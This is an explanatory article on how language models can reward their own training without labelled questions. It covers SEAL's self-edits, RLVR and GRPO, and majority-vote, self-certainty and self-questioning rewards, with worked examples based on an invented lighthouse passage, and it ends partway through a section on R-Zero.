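# Can language models improve themselves on unlabelled text when the reward needs questions and answers?

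## Why learning from text needs no labels but rewarding it does

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. Developers set the weights by training the network on an enormous body of ordinary documents, and the weights then usually stay fixed until the next round of training.

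Some recent methods let a model decide how to update its own weights, typically by writing its own training data (a self-edit). Reinforcement learning then favours the decisions that raise a test score. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known of these systems, SEAL, which needs a ready-made set of questions and answers for every passage. Most text is unlabelled, meaning that it has no questions, answers or scores attached. A model can train on such text as it is, but rewarding the model for what it learns seems to require the missing labels.

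### Training on a passage

Take an invented passage, about a lighthouse that does not exist, so that no model can already know the facts:

> The engineer Ruth Tarrant finished the Skerry Point lighthouse in 1871. She built it from basalt, because the local sandstone crumbled in salt air. Its lamp burned whale oil until 1902, when the harbour board put in an electric one. A storm destroyed the keeper's cottage in 1954, and nobody rebuilt it.

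Language models learn mainly by next-token prediction. The model gets the opening words of a text, gives its probabilities for what follows, and training compares them with the token that actually follows. Suppose that the model has read as far as "She built it from". It might spread its probability over brick, stone and granite and give "basalt" only 0.02. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability, here about 3.9. Training then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes "basalt" more probable. If the probability reaches 0.9 after a few passes, the loss at that position has dropped to about 0.1. Averaged over a document d of n tokens, the loss is

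loss(d) = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token t | all tokens before t)

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, write the same objective as a sum over every token of every document in a corpus. The formula needs no questions or marks because the right answer at each position is the next token. A ship's log or a forum thread will therefore serve as well as a textbook, and a model can start training on the lighthouse passage as soon as it arrives.

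Supervised finetuning uses the same arithmetic on examples that pair a prompt with a response. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, give the usual form for questions and answers, in which the model sees the question but the loss covers only the tokens of the answer:

loss(a) = −(1/m) × Σ log P(answer token t | question, answer tokens before t)

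where m is the number of tokens in the answer. Here somebody has to supply the pairs, although that somebody can be a model. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) draws the line in the same place, with further training on unlabelled text on one side and training on labelled examples on the other.

Updating all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, which is awkward for a method that has to try out many updates. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adapters as a cheaper way. Training leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns a small correction beside it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that for an input x the layer computes

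y = Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, one can either add BA to W permanently or discard the adapter and recover the original model exactly. This makes LoRA convenient for trying an update, testing the result and starting again.

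### Training on a reward

Next-token prediction corrects the model at every position in the text. Reinforcement learning usually provides much less feedback, often a single score for a finished response. The model samples a response (a rollout) to a prompt, a procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and training makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable and those of low-scoring rollouts less probable. Nobody has to write an ideal response, but the procedure has to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

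The reward often comes from a second neural network trained on people's preferences between responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after their initial pretraining, replaced this network with a rule and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The rule gives a fixed reward (10 in that recipe) if the response passes a correctness check and 0 otherwise. For school maths problems, the check extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the answer in the dataset. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) compare the RLVR objective with next-token prediction, which needs a corpus, whereas RLVR needs question-answer pairs and a verifier.

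A reward means little until one knows what the model would have scored anyway. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, and what remains (often rescaled) is the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, trains an extra network to estimate the baseline, typically one about as large as the model itself. Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the extra network. It samples several rollouts on the same question and takes their average reward as the baseline:

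advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that a model which has never seen the lighthouse passage gets the question "Which stone did the builder of the Skerry Point lighthouse use?" The reference answer, the one that a response is compared with, is "basalt". Four rollouts might go like this:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0 | −0.58 |
| Basalt | 1 | +1.73 |
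| Sandstone | 0 | −0.58 |
| Limestone | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433 when dividing by the number of rollouts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73. The exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by three instead of four would give advantages of 1.5 for the lucky guess and −0.5 for the other rollouts. Training raises or lowers the probability of every token in a rollout according to that rollout's advantage, with limits on how far one step can move it.

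With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the pass rate p, the share of rollouts that the check marks correct. A correct rollout gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and an incorrect one gets −√(p/(1−p)), so a correct answer weighs more the rarer it is. One success among 64 rollouts has an advantage of 7.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this extra weight on groups that are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect as a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. At a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1, every advantage is zero because all the rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing from the question. *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards such questions and keeps sampling until the batch is full of others. Automatically generated questions also have to be ones that the current model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

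RLVR and GRPO are separate choices, though they often appear together. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the combination. RLVR determines where the reward comes from, and GRPO is one algorithm for training on that reward. The Tulu 3 developers used PPO with verifiable rewards, and the original GRPO work used rewards from a learned network.

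### Did the update teach the model the passage?

Now suppose the rollout is a self-edit, in which the model reads the lighthouse passage and writes some training text, such as a paraphrase or a list of facts. LoRA training on that text produces an updated model, and a second self-edit produces a different one. Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each updated model so that it can favour the kind of self-edit that works better.

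The obvious way to score an update is to take the passage away and ask the updated model about it. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) named this task closed-book question answering. If the model answers "basalt", the update gets credit. But the trainer needs three things that the passage doesn't provide: the question about the stone, the reference answer, and a way to decide whether a response matches it.

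The loss could serve as a reward without labels, since it can be computed on any passage with very little compute and should fall as the model learns the passage. However, it measures how well the model continues that exact wording. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) distinguish between memorising a text and being able to extract the facts in it. A model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town and still fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in.

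One explanation, from *Where is the answer?* (Saito, Sohn and colleagues, 2024), is that during training the model learns each token as a continuation of all the particular tokens before it. In the lighthouse passage, "basalt" follows a sentence about Ruth Tarrant and then the words "She built it from". The question about the stone contains none of the words "She built it from basalt", and that sentence refers to the lighthouse only as "it". Jiang and colleagues describe the same obstacle in a Wikipedia article about a film, where the sentence about who edited it never names the film. A model can lower the loss by relying on the surrounding words, without forming a link between the lighthouse and its stone that a new question could use.

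Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and at its minimum of 1 a model predicts every token with certainty. A model can reach that minimum on a document and still miss many questions about it, which Jiang and colleagues call the "perplexity curse". Lower loss does tend to bring better answers in their experiments, so it is weak evidence of learning.

This weakness matters more for a reward than for a rough progress check, because a reward has to rank one update above another. Lee and colleagues describe a case where the ranking flips depending on the measure. Training on the original documents gave the facts higher probability in near-verbatim sentences than training only on retellings did, but the retellings gave better multiple-choice accuracy. If the reward were the fall in loss on the passage itself, reinforcement learning would also probably teach the model to copy, because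 a self-edit that repeated the passage word for word would be very hard to beat.

### The parts of a label

People often use "labels" for everything that a test adds to a text. Separating these additions is useful because a method can work without one and still need another.

Whether a model counts as having learned a text depends on the questions it is asked. "Which stone did the builder use?" tests one fact. "Did the lighthouse have electric light when the storm took the cottage?" requires the model to combine two dates, 1902 and 1954. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Knowing–Using Gap" for models that recall new facts when asked directly but cannot use them in questions that take further steps.

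The reference answer may already be in the text. "Basalt", for example, appears in the second sentence of the passage, so a person or model with the passage can copy it. But for "Was basalt a sensible choice?", the passage gives a reason without saying whether the choice was sensible. Reference answers can also be incomplete. Roberts and colleagues mention a question about where the United States launches space shuttles, for which the dataset accepted only "florida" and counted the Kennedy Space Center as wrong.

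The check can fail even when the question and the reference answer are both sound. Exact matching rejects "April 15th" when the reference answer is "April 15", another of their examples. A correct explanation of why Tarrant avoided sandstone can be worded in dozens of ways, so string comparison is nearly useless. A grader (a language model that scores responses) can handle this variety, perhaps with a rubric, which is a list of criteria, but its mistakes then become part of the reward. Some checks need no reference answer. For example, *Tulu 3* includes instructions with constraints that a short program can verify, such as a length limit.

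Labels can also enter through the benchmark, a set of questions with reference answers that someone chooses as the measure of success. If the benchmark is used only to measure the finished model, the training can still be called label-free. But developers often use it earlier. For the smallest Tulu 3 model, they tested saved versions every 100 training steps and kept the one with the best overall scores on two benchmarks. If a team selected its model this way, human answers would influence which version it released even if the reward used no labels.

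So "trained without labels" can be true of the reference answers and false of the questions, or true of the reward and false of the choice among saved versions. Five questions bring out the difference for any given method:

1. Who writes the question?
2. Who supplies the reference answer?
3. Who or what checks the response?
4. What does the text contribute?
5. Where do human labels or a stronger model still come in?

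The text might contribute a topic, the answer itself, or nothing. If a stronger model writes the questions or grades the responses, some of the improvement may come from that model rather than from the text or the model being trained.

In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on school maths problems, people write the questions and reference answers, and a rule compares the model's final number with the reference. This requires no stronger model, but every reward depends on a human label, and unlabelled text contributes nothing to the reward.

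## SEAL: rewarding self-written training data with ready-made questions

SEAL, which a group at MIT released in June 2025, rewards a model for the training data it writes, rather than for its answers as in reinforcement learning on school maths problems. If a copy of the model does well on a closed-book test after training on that data, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar data.

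### The two loops

Zweiger and colleagues train on pairs (C, τ), where C is the context the model has to learn from and τ is the test of whether it did. In the lighthouse example, C would be the passage, and τ might be five questions with reference answers, one of them about the stone.

An inner loop turns C into an updated model and a score:

1. The model reads C, but not τ, and writes a self-edit. In the main experiments the prompt asks for implications of the passage, so the self-edit might include "The Skerry Point lighthouse is made of basalt" and "Salt air damages the sandstone around Skerry Point".
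2. A program splits the self-edit at line breaks, adds the original passage, and trains a LoRA adapter on these short documents by next-token prediction, going through them ten times.
3. The adapted model answers the questions in τ without seeing C.
4. A grader compares each response with its reference answer. The share of correct responses is the score for that self-edit.

The line about basalt suggests why this could work better than training on the passage alone. It mentions the lighthouse's name and the stone together, as a question will, which the passage does not.

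The outer loop runs the inner loop for several self-edits on the same passage, discards the adapters, and trains the model to write self-edits like the best ones. The model mainly carries over a way of writing self-edits to the next passage, because the lighthouse facts were in the discarded adapters.

As a formula, the outer loop minimises

loss(θ) = −E[ r(SE, τ, θ) ]

where θ is the model's current weights, SE is a self-edit that the model writes for C, r is the reward, and E is the average over the pairs (C, τ) and over the self-edits that the model might write. The minus sign turns a reward to maximise into a loss to minimise.

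The reward r is unusual in including θ, because a self-edit's score depends on the weights it updates. In RLVR, "basalt" is correct whichever version of the model produced it, so a trainer could store the verdict and reuse it. But suppose a self-edit that is a bare list of facts lifts the model from one correct answer to four. After a round of outer training changes the weights, the same list might lift it only to two. Zweiger and colleagues therefore sample new self-edits from the current model in each round and test them on that same model.

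SEAL uses ReST-EM, a simpler method than GRPO and PPO, both of which made training unstable. The model samples self-edits, the inner loop scores them, and supervised finetuning trains the model on the successful ones. A self-edit gets a reward of 1 if it improves the model's performance on τ, and 0 otherwise. In the passage experiments, only the best of five self-edits for each passage gets a 1.

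It may not be obvious that this is reinforcement learning at all. With N passages and M self-edits for each, the gradient of the loss is approximately

−(1/NM) × Σ r × ∇ log P(SE | C)

where the sum runs over all N × M self-edits. The approximation treats r as a constant, ignoring that a change in θ would also change the scores. Any self-edit with a reward of 0 drops out of the sum. The terms that remain are, up to a constant factor, the ordinary finetuning gradient for the self-edits with a reward of 1.

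Suppose that five self-edits on the lighthouse passage lead to average scores of 0.40, 0.53, 0.27, 0.67 and 0.47. ReST-EM trains the model on the one that scored 0.67 and ignores the others, whereas GRPO would also have pushed the model away from the one that scored 0.27. The scores are coarse. With about five questions per passage, the score on a single test can change only in steps of about 20 percentage points, so the developers repeat each update and test with three random seeds and average the results. Some self-edits will still score highest by luck.

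### Results on Wikipedia passages

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the model can answer its questions easily with the passage in view but not reliably without it. They ran two rounds of ReST-EM, each with 50 passages, then tested the model on 974 questions about 200 other passages.

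They tested in two ways. In one, the model trains on a single passage, answers the questions about it, and goes back to its original weights before the next. In the other, it trains on all 200 passages in one run, with five self-edits for each, and then answers all 974 questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
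| None (base model) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edits, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model answers about a third of the questions correctly without training on the passage, presumably because it met much of the same material in pretraining. Training on the passage alone adds less than one point, which fits the earlier finding that a model can learn a text without being able to answer questions about it. Also training on implications the model wrote before any reinforcement learning adds another 6.2 points, and reinforcement learning adds a further 7.3.

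The comparison with GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, drew a lot of the attention to SEAL. The scores differ by 0.7 points, about seven questions out of 974, so it is safer to say that the two sets of training data worked equally well. That is still a good result for a 7-billion-weight model, but GPT-4.1 wrote its data from the plain implications prompt, with no training on what helps Qwen.

When the model trains on 200 passages together, SEAL's data beats GPT-4.1's by 4.4 points, but beats the self-edits the model wrote before SEAL's training by only 2.8. The lead over GPT-4.1's data may not be robust. SLT Creative's summary page, *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data in this setting. The page was updated after the MIT group revised its paper, so these figures may come from the revision.

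### Eight grid puzzles

SEAL's other experiment uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) instead of passages. In each puzzle, a few pairs of grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to one more grid. Here C is the set of example pairs and τ is the remaining grid with its correct output.

The self-edit is a short list of settings for training on the examples. The model switches four kinds of extra training examples on or off (such as rotated or flipped grids) and chooses a learning rate, a number of passes over the data, and whether the loss covers all tokens or only the output. Zweiger and colleagues used a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and sampled 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles. They kept the self-edits that led to a correct grid, except those that required more than 375 training steps.

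The model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. The model solved none of the puzzles without a weight update, and all of them with a configuration that people had tuned by hand.

Zweiger and colleagues picked these puzzles because the small model could solve them with the right training settings, so the hand-tuned configuration's perfect score was nearly guaranteed. And since one configuration works for every puzzle, the model may have learned only a single good list of settings. They largely accept this when they explain why 11 training puzzles were enough. The experiment shows that rewarding the updated model's performance can teach useful training settings. It has little bearing on unlabelled text, because even the context is made up of inputs paired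 with correct outputs.

### Where the labels are

In the passage experiment, the labels come from SQuAD, which VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* describes as more than 100,000 crowd-sourced question-answer pairs based on Wikipedia articles. People therefore chose which facts in each passage to ask about, and their answers determine which self-edits SEAL rewards.

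GPT-4.1 marks each response yes or no, using a prompt that contains the question, the reference answer and the response. It is instructed to ignore its own knowledge and accept any response that fully conveys the reference answer without contradicting it. This avoids the problems of exact matching but brings in a stronger model, though only to recognise paraphrases. If GPT-4.1 follows the prompt, it adds no facts about the passage.

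Labels have a further use in choosing the inner loop's settings. The developers searched over learning rates, adapter sizes, batch sizes and numbers of passes, with a grid of 200 combinations for single passages. Such a search needs a score for each combination, and the obvious one is accuracy on labelled questions.

Some descriptions of SEAL don't make clear where the questions come from. MIT EECS's news article *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* says that the model "quizzes itself" on each self-edit, but the model is answering questions it didn't write.

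SEAL's training data is easy to confuse with its test questions, because SEAL can also write questions and answers as training data. One of the alternative prompts, "self-qa", is an instruction to rewrite the passage in a question-answer format. Suppose the model misreads the lighthouse passage and writes "What is the lighthouse made of? Sandstone." The adapter trains on this pair, and the updated model answers "sandstone". This is wrong according to the human reference answer, "basalt", so the self-edit loses to a better one. If the model's own pair had been the test, the same mistake would have earned a reward, teaching the model to prefer bad self-edits.

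Zweiger and colleagues list SEAL's dependence on labels as a limitation, under the heading "context-dependent evaluation". Every context must come with its own test, and this requirement "prevents RL training of SEAL from scaling to unlabeled corpora". They propose letting the model also write the evaluation questions "while the original content is still in context". Later systems have put this idea into practice.

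The limitation affects SEAL's training more than its use. Once the model has learned to write good self-edits, it can read a new passage, write a self-edit and update its weights without any questions. The 200 evaluation passages had questions only so that the researchers could measure the result. And τ doesn't have to consist of questions. Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's developers, told VentureBeat that any downstream task with a computable reward would work. But a page of ordinary text has no computable reward except the loss.

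### What the labelled reward buys

SEAL's headline score of 47.0% comes from a single prompt, which asks for a list of implications. Zweiger and colleagues also trained the model with four others. Two ask for a "long" or "very long" list of implications, one asks for several rewritings of the passage, and the last is the self-qa prompt. The scores are again percentages, for one passage at a time:

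| Prompt | Before reinforcement learning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Long implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Very long implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Self-qa | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Asking an untrained model to rewrite the passage gives 49.4%, more than SEAL reaches after two rounds with the implications prompt. Adding the word "long" to the implications prompt is nearly as good, with a gain of 9.6 points, compared with 7.3 from two rounds of reinforcement learning with 750 model updates each.

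The researchers tried the longer prompts because reinforcement learning was making some self-edits much longer. The reward was therefore partly teaching the model to write more, which a person can simply ask for. But more length doesn't always help, since before reinforcement learning the very long list scores 4.3 points below the long one.

Reinforcement learning still helped with every prompt, by an average of 6.9 points across the five. Zweiger and colleagues report a gain of roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but this is true of only four. The long-implications prompt gained 3.1 points after one round and 2.5 after two. With 974 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points even if the questions are treated as independent, so a gain of that size is not very reliable.

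The labelled reward seems to add about seven points on this test, while a good choice of prompt adds up to 12. But choosing the prompt also depends on labels, because nobody could have known that "rewrite" would beat "self-qa" by 12 points without running both and scoring them on labelled questions. Zweiger and colleagues mention earlier work that found prompts for question-answer pairs more effective than prompts for implications, yet here the untrained self-qa prompt came last. Someone who picks the best row of the table is using the same labels as the outer loop, but by hand and with five options to choose from.

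The reinforcement learning does make the choice of prompt matter less, shrinking the gap between the best and worst prompts from 12.1 points to 8.6. That would be useful for an unfamiliar kind of document, where nobody knows the best prompt in advance. But the reinforcement learning would need a labelled test for that kind of document.

### What the reward costs

SEAL's reward is slow to compute, even when the questions already exist. Most rewards for language models take one pass through a network or a comparison of two strings, but SEAL has to finetune a model and test it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds for each self-edit.

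One round uses 50 passages, 5 self-edits for each and 3 random seeds:

50 × 5 × 3 = 750 updates

This takes about six hours on two H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips), or 12 GPU-hours. Each passage therefore takes 15 updates and 0.24 GPU-hours, so one round over a million passages would take 15 million updates and 240,000 GPU-hours. That is almost 14 years on two H100s, or ten days on a cluster of 1,000. A large developer could do this, but it is a lot of compute for a million paragraphs. At five questions per passage, the round would also need about five million questions with reference answers, roughly fifty times as many as SQuAD contains.

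SEAL matched GPT-4.1's data after two rounds of 50 passages, or about 500 questions, and further rounds brought diminishing returns. For encyclopaedia paragraphs and short factual questions, the method may need only a few hundred labels. The case for a reward on unlabelled text therefore depends on other kinds of text, such as proofs, contracts, source code or the ship's log, where the best self-edit could look quite different and a question about a single fact would not test what matters. Pari told VentureBeat that the team had not tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new domains.

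The reward also depends only on questions about the current passage, so a self-edit that teaches the lighthouse facts but damages everything else scores as well as a harmless one. Zweiger and colleagues tested for this damage by giving a model a series of passages, keeping each update, and retesting it on all the earlier passages. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated, though it didn't collapse. They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when earlier performance falls. *STABLE*, a follow-up built on SEAL's code, adds a gate that limits how adapters merge into the model when measures of damage cross a threshold. One measure is the drop in exact-match accuracy, which again requires reference answers. Another, the shift in the model's output probabilities, can be computed without them.

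### Letting the model choose its own template

In SEAL, a person writes the prompt that the model follows to create training data. Because the prompt matters so much, an obvious next step is to let the model write it too. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, using Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before it answers. In each round, the model proposed five templates, each with an instruction for creating training data and a set of training settings. It then applied each template three times to each of 50 SQuAD passages, again producing 750 self-edits. The reward still came from SQuAD's questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers.

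One version of the system had no memory of earlier templates and drifted towards metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. A metaphor such as "X is like a gear in a machine" seems unlikely to help anyone remember a date. This version's score stayed between 26% and 29% on the 200 test passages.

The other version kept an archive of templates and showed the model the two best and two worst so far. It scored 4.4% at first, because the model had chosen a learning rate that ruined the updated copies. The score rose to 45.1% after two rounds of training, then fell to 36.5%. SEAL's rewrite prompt scored 50.3% in the same setup with no training.

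The archive's success was also partly due to human input. Cheong and colleagues initially stocked it with SEAL's best and worst templates and their accuracies, and no template the model proposed displaced the top two. By the end, nearly all the proposals blended those two, asking for paraphrases followed by a list of implications. Training on the winners had narrowed the search until the five proposals had almost no variety, with a measure of their similarity to each other rising from 0.81 to 0.98.

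The result for the rewrite prompt is more troubling for SEAL. In the original experiments, two rounds of reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49.4% to 55.6%. In Cheong and colleagues' experiments, four rounds lowered it from 50.3% to 40.7%, with the same kind of labelled reward. Unlike the original experiments, theirs left the source passage out of the training data, so that any improvement would have to come from the self-edit. They also kept the two best self-edits for each passage instead of one, and reused settings tuned for an older model. Cheong and colleagues note that the rewrites got shorter over the rounds, and suggest that the filter may have come to favour short, safe rewrites that dropped facts. None of these explanations has been tested yet, but the decline is a warning that human questions and answers don't guarantee a useful training signal, even on the dataset where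 SEAL had worked.

### Deciding when to use SEAL

A self-edit about a passage should help a model answer questions about that passage. In *Agentic-TTT*, Lu and Kankanhalli (2026) measured the effect of generating a self-edit for every query. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a stream of 176 queries from eight domains and scored each answer as 0 or 1.

Always using SEAL raised the average score on passage questions from 0.040 to 0.467, but lowered it from 0.526 to 0.158 on mathematics and from 0.250 to about 0.014 on code. Over all the queries it scored 0.248, slightly below the 0.256 of a model that just answered. The samples are small (the drop in mathematics is seven problems out of 19), but drops this large are hard to attribute to chance. The test used only SEAL's inner loop, in which a prompted model writes implications of the text and trains on them together with the text. Lu and Kankanhalli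 describe no reinforcement learning of the self-edits, and a model trained that way to write them might do less harm.

Their own system trains a model to decide whether to update at all. For each query it can store material for later, train an adapter by one of five methods (SEAL among them), load an adapter that it made earlier, or answer. The reward is

reward = gain in score − cost of the extra compute − penalty for invalid actions

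where the gain is relative to the answer of the unmodified model. This policy reached 0.510 overall, about double the score of answering directly. Over three runs it corrected 141 answers that the plain model had got wrong and spoiled 7 that it had got right. On passage questions it gained 0.347, somewhat less than always using SEAL.

Stale scores are much less of a problem in this design because the underlying model stays frozen and the adapter that learns the decisions is separate from the adapters that learn the material. The value of a given update therefore doesn't change during training, so Lu and Kankanhalli can run the update three times, store the average gain and look it up later. SEAL can't do this because its outer loop keeps changing the weights that the self-edits are applied to.

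The overall gain probably overstates what a user would see. Lu and Kankanhalli chose the benchmark's queries so that some form of updating helps about 65% of them. They drew most of the mathematics queries from a set of 500 problems, and only 7% of that set met their criterion for a large gain from the updating method they had tried on it. Training also still needs labels, because every reward in the reinforcement learning depends on a reference answer or an executable test. They chose tasks that have one or the other so that they wouldn't need a grader. The trained policy has no such check on a new query, and has to rely on what worked for similar queries in training.

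In SEAL's experiments on passages, people wrote the questions and reference answers, and GPT-4.1, a stronger model, checks the responses against those answers. The passage supplies the facts for the self-edit, but it affects the reward only through the questions people wrote about it. Every reward therefore depends on human labels, and the choice of prompt and training settings probably does too.

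## Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers

The model's most common answer to a question can replace the human-written reference answer that SEAL uses. This substitute needs the least extra compute, because reinforcement learning already samples several rollouts on each question and counting their answers takes almost no more.

### Votes and confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on benchmark questions without using the answers. The model produces N rollouts on a question, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the most common answer serves as the reference:

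reward for rollout i = 1 if answer i is the most common of the N answers, otherwise 0

The rest is ordinary GRPO. Zuo and colleagues used 64 rollouts for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight maths model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard US school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On MATH-500 it improved almost as fast as a model trained with the true answers to the same questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

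Other models gained less. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) cites earlier work in which Qwen's maths models improved even under random rewards, so some of TTRL's headline gain may not come from the vote.

A confidence reward doesn't even need to compare answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, score each response by its self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform:

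self-certainty = −(1 / nV) × Σ log(V × p)

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the size of the vocabulary, p is the probability of a given token at a given position, and the sum covers every possible token at every position. If all tokens are equally probable, the score is 0. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The score does not depend on whether the favoured token is correct.

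Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with each kind of reward. These are percentages of correct answers on two maths benchmarks and one programming benchmark:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

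Replacing the true answers with a vote among the model's own answers barely reduced performance here. Rewarding self-certainty gave slightly worse results on maths but improved programming, which the other two rewards did not.

### When the majority is wrong

For example, a model might generate eight rollouts for each of two questions. One is "A lamp burned whale oil from 1871 to 1902. How many years was that?" The other, from a passage the model has never seen, asks which stone the builder of the Skerry Point lighthouse used.

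| Question | Answer | Rollouts | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 31 | 5 | Yes | 1 | +0.77 |
| Years | 32 | 2 | No | 0 | −1.29 |
| Years | 30 | 1 | No | 0 | −1.29 |
| Stone | Granite | 5 | No | 1 | +0.77 |
| Stone | Sandstone | 2 | No | 0 | −1.29 |
| Stone | Basalt | 1 | Yes | 0 | −1.29 |

Five of the eight rollouts agree in both cases, so the advantages are identical. Training reinforces "granite" as strongly as "31", and makes "basalt", the one correct answer about the stone, less probable. If the reward had used the true reference answer, the basalt rollout would have had an advantage of +2.65.

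TTRL nevertheless worked on AIME, where the majority answer was at first correct for only 37% of the questions. Even so, 92% of the rewards were the same as the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does unless it matches the majority answer, as the two sandstone rollouts show. Suppose the model had answered "granite", which is also wrong, twice and six other wrong stones once each. Six of the eight rewards would be right, but both granite answers would get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.73. A high share of correct rewards is therefore much stronger evidence that training discourages wrong answers than that it encourages right ones.

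More rollouts do not help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the risk that a sample of rollouts misses the model's most likely answer from the risk that this answer is wrong. Extra rollouts reduce only the first risk. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. By their bound, a majority vote is wrong at least 73% of the time with 65 rollouts and more than 99% of the time with 257. They conclude that such a majority generally cannot be identified or corrected without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a popular wrong answer's share of the vote grows from round to round, and proposes checking answers with tools.

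### Generating the questions as well

TTRL and self-certainty still require a supply of questions. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, start from a single prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model acts as a proposer, which writes a question, and as a solver, which answers it N times. The solver's reward is the majority vote, and the proposer's reward depends on how the vote went:

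proposer reward = 1 if 1 < votes for the most common answer < N, otherwise 0

A unanimous vote suggests that the question was too easy, and N different answers suggest that it was too hard. The proposer and solver share the same weights, so the proposer's answer is no more trustworthy than the solver's, and Chen and colleagues don't use it as the reference. For programming, however, they have the proposer supply five unit tests with each problem, since testing a program is often easier than writing it. The solver's reward is the share of tests that its program passes.

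Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. The programming version of the model rose from 32.0% to 39.1% on Codeforces problems. However, rewarding format instead of agreement raised the linear equations score to 55.3%, about 70% of the gain. Rewarding agreement made much more difference in multiplication, where rewarding format raised the score only to 82.6%.

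Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train the proposer and the solver as separate models that start from the same weights. Instead of merely ruling out the extremes, their proposer's reward favours questions that split the solver's answers evenly. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, writes it as

reward = 1 − 2 × |s − 1/2|

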